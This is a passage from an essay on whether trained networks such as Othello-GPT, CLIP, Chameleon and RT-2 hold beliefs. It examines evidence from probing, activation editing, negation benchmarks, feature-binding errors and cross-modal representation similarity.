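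They found the same fault in some Othello networks. According to Cao and colleagues' summary, a network trained on real championship games may allow a move after one opening but reject it after another that leads to the same board. If the network has to continue from a few legal moves it didn't choose, it goes on to make illegal moves in most games. The network trained on random games doesn't have this problem. Similarly, the taxi networks trained on random journeys had a better map than those trained on the shortest journeys.

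The difference probably comes from what helps with prediction. When the moves are random, the position is the only guide to what may come next. Experts also have habits, so a network trained on their games can do well by learning which moves usually follow which openings. This recalls the objection that text prediction is judged by fidelity to the writer rather than by truth. Training rewards the championship network for predicting what experts do, and only indirectly for being right about the board.

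In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and different coauthors tested whether a network trained on planetary orbits had learned Newton's laws. The network predicted the planets' future positions extremely well. They then trained it a little further on a new task, predicting the force acting on a planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its answers. A network that had relied on Newton's law of gravitation should have learned this task easily. But the formulas they recovered made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

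This is good evidence against ascribing the law of gravitation to that network, but not against ascribing beliefs about where the planets are. Kepler predicted the position of Mars very well without Newton's law. The same study trained Othello networks further on new tasks and found that they tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. This is a bigger problem for ascribing a belief about the whole board to the network. But edits to one disc change the predicted moves correctly, so the network must distinguish boards at least when the difference matters to its next move.

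### How the models do on each criterion

Othello-GPT meets the accuracy criterion about as well as any system could, and the comparison with an untrained network supports the result. Credences about hidden states are also easy to read, but this is often weaker evidence because they can be read from an untrained network too. V-JEPA is accurate about simple films but has not been shown to be accurate about complex ones.

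The coherence results depend on the training data. There is fairly good evidence that networks trained on random games have a single view of the board, but those trained on expert games or efficient taxi routes fail in ways that would be considered serious in paraphrase tests on language models. For the failing networks, a list of formulas about the board or the streets would be misleading even if a probe could read each one correctly, because the network doesn't treat their consequences as settled. The mixed Othello networks handle uncertainty between two boards much as someone with a disjunctive belief would. This supports the description reading, but not the idea of an inner "or".

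Uniformity holds across squares, related games and even scrambled codes, but it fails when researchers give a network a new task, as with the orbits. Stalnaker's account doesn't require uniformity, so on that account this failure wouldn't by itself rule out belief.

The evidence that the model uses its internal representations is stronger for Othello-GPT than for language models. When researchers change a disc in the model's internal board, the rules of Othello determine which moves it should then list as legal, and it nearly always lists them, even for boards that no game could produce. Nobody has comparable evidence for V-JEPA. Othello-GPT still uses its board only to list legal moves, so the case for ascribing beliefs to it is weak by Bennett's standard, which requires varied behaviour that only a belief would unify.

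## Models that combine words with images and action

Othello-GPT can take in and produce only moves, so nobody can ask it where the discs are. A multimodal model, which handles text together with images, sound, video or action, can answer English questions about a picture. It might be translating what it has learned from pictures into English. Or it might have one set of beliefs from pictures and another from text, which agree often enough to look like a single set.

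Images usually enter a language model in three steps. Software cuts the image into small patches, a vision network turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small connecting network converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The same layers then process the patches and the words of the question as one sequence. This doesn't guarantee that the model represents shared content across patches and words, because a layer could keep information from patches in one set of directions and information from words in another.

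### A red cup to the left of a blue cup

Suppose a model receives a photograph of a red cup, a, and a blue cup, b, with the red one on the viewer's left. The matching formula is

Red(a) ∧ Blue(b) ∧ LeftOf(a, b).

Suppose also that the model is certain there is one cup of each colour and has a credence of 0.95 in the whole formula. A coherent believer would then respond as follows.

| Statement | Credence |
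|---|---|
| The red cup is to the left of the blue cup | 0.95 |
| The blue cup is to the right of the red cup | 0.95 |
| From left to right, the cups are red and blue | 0.95 |
| The red cup is not to the left of the blue cup | 0.05 |

A model that accepts both the first and the last statement is probably ignoring "not" and checking only whether the words suit the picture.

A model that accepts the first statement and rejects the second may be unable to convert "left" into "right". Researchers could check by describing the cups in words, without the photograph, and asking again. If the model then answers correctly, it can make the inference, and the fault lies in how it connects the picture with the words.

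A model might also say that the blue cup is on the left, getting the objects, colours and relation right but combining them wrongly. Researchers could test whether it has swapped the colours or the places by using a chipped red cup and asking what colour the chipped cup is. An answer of "blue" would mean that the model has swapped the colours.

None of this shows whether a picture and a sentence change the same belief. For that, they need to conflict. Suppose the photograph is blurred and favours "red on the left" by 9 to 1. A friend who is right 80% of the time says that the blue cup is on the left, which favours the opposite by 4 to 1. If the model began with even odds and the two sources err independently, its credence that the red cup is on the left should be

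9 ÷ (9 + 4) = 0.69.

The result should be the same whichever source comes first and however the question is worded. A model with separate stores might use only the photograph for one wording and output 0.9, but use only the friend's remark for another and output 0.2.

### Features shared by pictures and words

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic analysed their model Claude 3 Sonnet with a sparse auto-encoder, a network that redescribes each activation using a few active units out of many (in this case, about 100 out of up to 34 million). Chalmers discusses the best-known unit, which responded both to passages about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it. When the researchers amplified this unit, Claude kept bringing up the bridge.

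A picture and a sentence can therefore activate the same component, and that component affects what the model says. But it also responded to other bridges, and it seems to correspond to a concept rather than a proposition. It would presumably be active for both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is closed".

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that models represent similar content in similar ways, whatever its form. They took the name from a theory that one region of the human brain combines information from different senses. In two image-text models, LLaVA and Chameleon, a photograph produced activations more like those of its own caption than those of other captions. Neither model was directly trained to produce this similarity.

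To test whether Chameleon uses this shared content, they showed it two-colour pictures. They replaced the activations at the patches of one colour with a vector computed from the words for that colour and a new one, then asked the model which two colours the picture contained. At the best layer, it named the new colour and the untouched one more than 80% of the time. If the vector had only made the model more likely to say the new colour's name, it could have spoiled the answer about the other colour too.

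This is good evidence that word vectors can stand in for what the model sees, at least for simple colours. But there were only 48 cases, and Chameleon couldn't answer questions about where the colours were, even without editing. So we can't draw conclusions from the experiment about beliefs like LeftOf(a, b).

A test with sounds comes closer to showing belief. Wu and colleagues played animal noises to SALMONN, a model that handles audio and text, and asked whether the animal was a mammal. When they shifted the model's activations from a mammal's name towards a non-mammal's, "yes" became less likely. The reverse shift made it more likely. The new name wasn't a possible answer to the question, so the model must have used it to reach one. The test resembles the umbrella experiment that Herrmann and Levinstein imagined.

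Wu and colleagues also gave language models English sentences and logical formulas. For "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake", the formula makes Eleanor the seller and Evelyn the recipient. The models' activations for such sentences were generally closer to their activations for the right formula than to their activations for one with the names swapped, though an older model, BLOOM, did little better than chance. The shared content therefore includes some information about who did what, as well as which people and things are involved.

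### Networks that have never met

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the bolder claim that networks trained separately, some on images and some on text, develop more similar representations as they grow and approach a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, a translation between pictures and words should become easier to find even without joint training.

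Their measure compares neighbours. Take a photograph of a cup and its caption. List the k photographs that the vision network represents most similarly to this one, and the k captions that the language model represents most similarly to its caption. Then

score = number of photograph–caption pairs on both lists ÷ k.

With k = 10 and three pairs in common, the score is 0.3. Averaging over many photographs gives the score for the two networks.

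In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that this score depends heavily on the number of pairs in the collection. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, a vision network and a language model scored 0.135 (chance would give about 0.01). With 15 million pairs, their score fell to 0.008, but two vision networks or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. In the larger collection, the photograph nearest to one of a car might show another car in the same pose, while the nearest caption might describe the same make of car. The score stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the collection, so the networks do agree about broad categories.

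Other critics question the evidence that networks are converging. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. When they corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores from shuffled pairs, the convergence in overall structure largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed on which items were neighbours. Koepke and colleagues reply that in a collection of about a thousand items, being neighbours means little more than belonging to the same broad category.

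The hypothesis has also had some support. Koepke and colleagues found that the link between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks levels off for recent models. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) found that the link continues when the captions are clean and informative. With detailed captions, similarity correlated at 0.66 with scores on a general knowledge test, but not significantly with scores on a mathematics test. The best pairs of vision and language networks had a similarity of just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for pairs of networks of the same kind.

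*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that without a criterion for what fixes a representation's content, the similarity may be a spurious correlation. This is close to Newman's point about the coins in a drawer. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) adds that the statistical model of reality Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations couldn't converge on it.

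Neighbour scores measure whether two networks sort things similarly, not whether they take the same things to be true. Two encyclopedias could arrange the same topics in the same way and contradict each other on every fact. The scores also depend on how captions are worded. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) separates a caption's representation into a part shared by descriptions of the same scene and a part specific to that caption. This is another example of the noisy mapping, and it suggests that researchers should average over several captions before comparing networks.

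### There is no boat

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, presents the clearest difficulty with truth and falsity. It consists of an image network and a text network, trained together to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tests models of this type on NegBench, a benchmark of about 79,000 examples. In one task, the model has to choose the right caption for a picture from four that differ in what they affirm or deny.

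CLIP-type models scored at most 39% on everyday photographs, where guessing would give 25%. On another set of photographs, CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption said what was in the picture, but only 3% of the time when it said only what was absent. A score so far below chance suggests a systematic mistake. CLIP may be matching the word "dog" and ignoring the negation, which would make "This image does not include a dog" seem a good caption for a picture of a dog. Larger versions did no better, but extra training on captions with negations raised the score from 39% to 54%.

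It is doubtful whether CLIP's scores express beliefs. They measure how similar a picture and a caption are, and "no boat" is in one sense about boats. But CLIP may have the information it needs to handle negation. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP's text network already encodes negation but makes little use of it, and that pushing the activations in the right direction helps. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that performance on negated captions varied by up to 27.5 percentage points between languages, even for models trained to be multilingual.

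Models that answer in words do better, but they make the same kind of mistake. In *NegVQA* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues asked 20 models questions such as "Who did not write this book?", with two possible answers. The best model fell from 92.2% on the ordinary questions to 72.7% on the negated ones. People scored 89% on a sample of 100. Suppose that model ignored "not" on a fraction f of the questions and was otherwise as accurate as before. Its score would be

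0.922 × (1 − f) + 0.078 × f,

which equals 0.727 when f is about 0.23. This also explains why some larger models did worse than smaller ones. If a model ignores "not", knowing the answer to the original question makes it more likely to be wrong.

Newer models still have this problem. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, neither of which is its maker's strongest model. They took questions each model had answered correctly, added a negation and counted how often the answer stayed the same. On two sets of questions about pictures, Luna gave the same answer 39% and 43% of the time, and Sonnet 26% and 31%. Both models did so more often on average when there was no picture. So the problem seems to come mainly from how models handle negated questions, not from how they connect pictures and words.

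Some repetitions may not be errors of belief. "What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model might answer "Madrid" because it takes the "not" for a slip. In the two-cups test, the model only has to judge a negated statement, which should be easier. But Yoon and colleagues also found that the open models they tested were more likely to repeat an answer they were more confident in. A coherent believer who was more confident that Madrid is the capital would also be more confident that "Madrid" is the wrong answer to the negated question.

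Researchers found components in some of these models that weaken the original answer and strengthen another of the same type, such as "Paris". This usually gives an acceptable answer, but it differs from "not" in an algebra of propositions, which maps each proposition to the one that is true in exactly the situations where the original is false.

### Which cup is red

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) relates models' mistakes about which object has which colour to a theory of human vision by the psychologist Anne Treisman. Treisman held that people put an object's features together by attending to one place at a time. Otherwise, they may swap features between objects and see a red circle beside a blue square as a blue circle beside a red square. Image-text models process all patches of an image at once, so they may make the same mistake.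 *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which models' descriptions of a scene became steadily less accurate as more of its objects shared features. A model that passes a test with two cups could therefore still fail one with ten.

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause in Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model. They found that it represents two objects as moderately similar if the objects share only a colour or only a shape. We would expect this if colour and shape each contribute a reusable part. When the model had to find a green T, its attention went mostly to wrong objects that shared a feature with the target, such as green Ls and red Ts.

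Training models to write down the coordinates of each object in turn eliminated these errors on the tasks the researchers studied. Molmo already had such training, and its attention moved from object to object as it wrote. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the coordinates changed to match.

These mistakes are evidence for recombinable parts, as Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argued about people who misremember which object had which colour. But the parts may combine by location, as they do on a map. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that image-text models use an index for an object's place to keep its features together, whatever those features are, and traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism. This fits the description reading but only partly supports the structure reading, because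 being marked at the same place isn't the same as being predicate and argument.

### When words or habits win

In 2021, OpenAI researchers stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Prior knowledge can also mislead models. In 2025, An Vo and colleagues showed leading models a version of the Adidas logo with four stripes instead of three, and the models typically failed to detect the extra stripe.

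Relying on prior knowledge can be reasonable. Nearly every such logo has three stripes, so a coherent believer who glimpsed a blurred one should probably say three. But a clear picture should outweigh that expectation, and a paper label on an apple is very weak evidence that the apple is an iPod.

These failures could have two causes. The model might combine the picture with the text or the expectation in one judgement but give the picture too little weight, or it might represent four stripes correctly in one place and take its answer from another. Probes could help to distinguish these. If the activations at the image patches represent four stripes while the model answers "three", and editing those activations to represent five doesn't change the answer, then the model has a correct representation that it isn't using to answer. That would be much better evidence for separate stores than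 the wrong answer alone.

### What a caption leaves out

Verbal descriptions usually leave out visual detail, such as the exact shade of a red cup or the curve of its handle. Koepke and colleagues compared vision networks with language models given captions of up to 500 words per picture. Longer captions increased the similarity only up to between 100 and 250 words, where it was still well below the similarity between two vision networks. They conclude that missing information doesn't fully explain the gap, and that the two kinds of network organise fine detail differently.

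Chalmers suggests two ways of recording the rich content of perception. One is to give the interpreter the experience itself, for example by showing them a shade of red. This is quick and needs no vocabulary, but it relies on the interpreter's eyesight, so it doesn't help someone who is colour-blind. It also can't show that the system's state is anything like the interpreter's.

The other way is to specify the content less fully, for example with a mathematical description of redness, which a formal language can easily express. Screens commonly encode a colour as three numbers for red, green and blue light, so an observer could write Colour(a, 196, 32, 38) even though English has no word for that shade. The numbers should be only as precise as the system's own distinctions, so if it treats 196 and 198 alike in everything it does, the formula should give a range. This would also suit someone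 who thinks that seeing has nonconceptual content, since the formula doesn't imply that the system has a concept of that shade.

Vision-language-action models take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements for a robot. An early example is RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. Its developers trained it on images and text from the web and on recordings of robots at work. It wrote each movement of the robot's arm as a short string of whole numbers, much as it would write a word. Asked to pick up the extinct animal, it chose a toy dinosaur from the objects on a table. It used the camera image to identify the dinosaur, but it could have learned only from the web data that dinosaurs are extinct.

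This is some of the best evidence that one state can draw on both pictures and words, because the result is an action rather than another sentence. It also partly meets Bennett's standard. The robot's movements would differ with the position of the toy and the wording of the request, but their common feature is that each makes sense if the toy is a dinosaur in a certain place.

But the web data didn't teach RT-2 any physical skills beyond those in the robot recordings. A formula can state where the toy is and how far the arm moved, yet someone could know all of this and still be unable to pick the toy up. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued in the 1940s that knowing how to do something doesn't consist in knowing facts about it. If he was right, a skill isn't a belief, so leaving it out of a formula doesn't leave out a belief.

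### How much of it is translation

Here, a sentence translates a non-verbal state if the two are true in the same situations and changing either one changes the model's verdict on the other. By this standard, words translate some of these models' non-verbal states. Editing Chameleon's image patches with word vectors changed the colours it reported, and editing SALMONN's activations for a sound changed what it concluded about the animal. We wouldn't expect these effects if the models' verbal and non-verbal beliefs were unconnected.

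The evidence is weaker for arrangements of several objects, because a model may register every feature correctly and still accept the wrong sentence. Its answer therefore doesn't reliably show what it has seen. A robot could be tested further with the two cups. While its camera was covered, someone could tell it that the cups had swapped places and then ask for the red one. If it reached to the right before looking, a sentence would have changed a belief that came from a picture.
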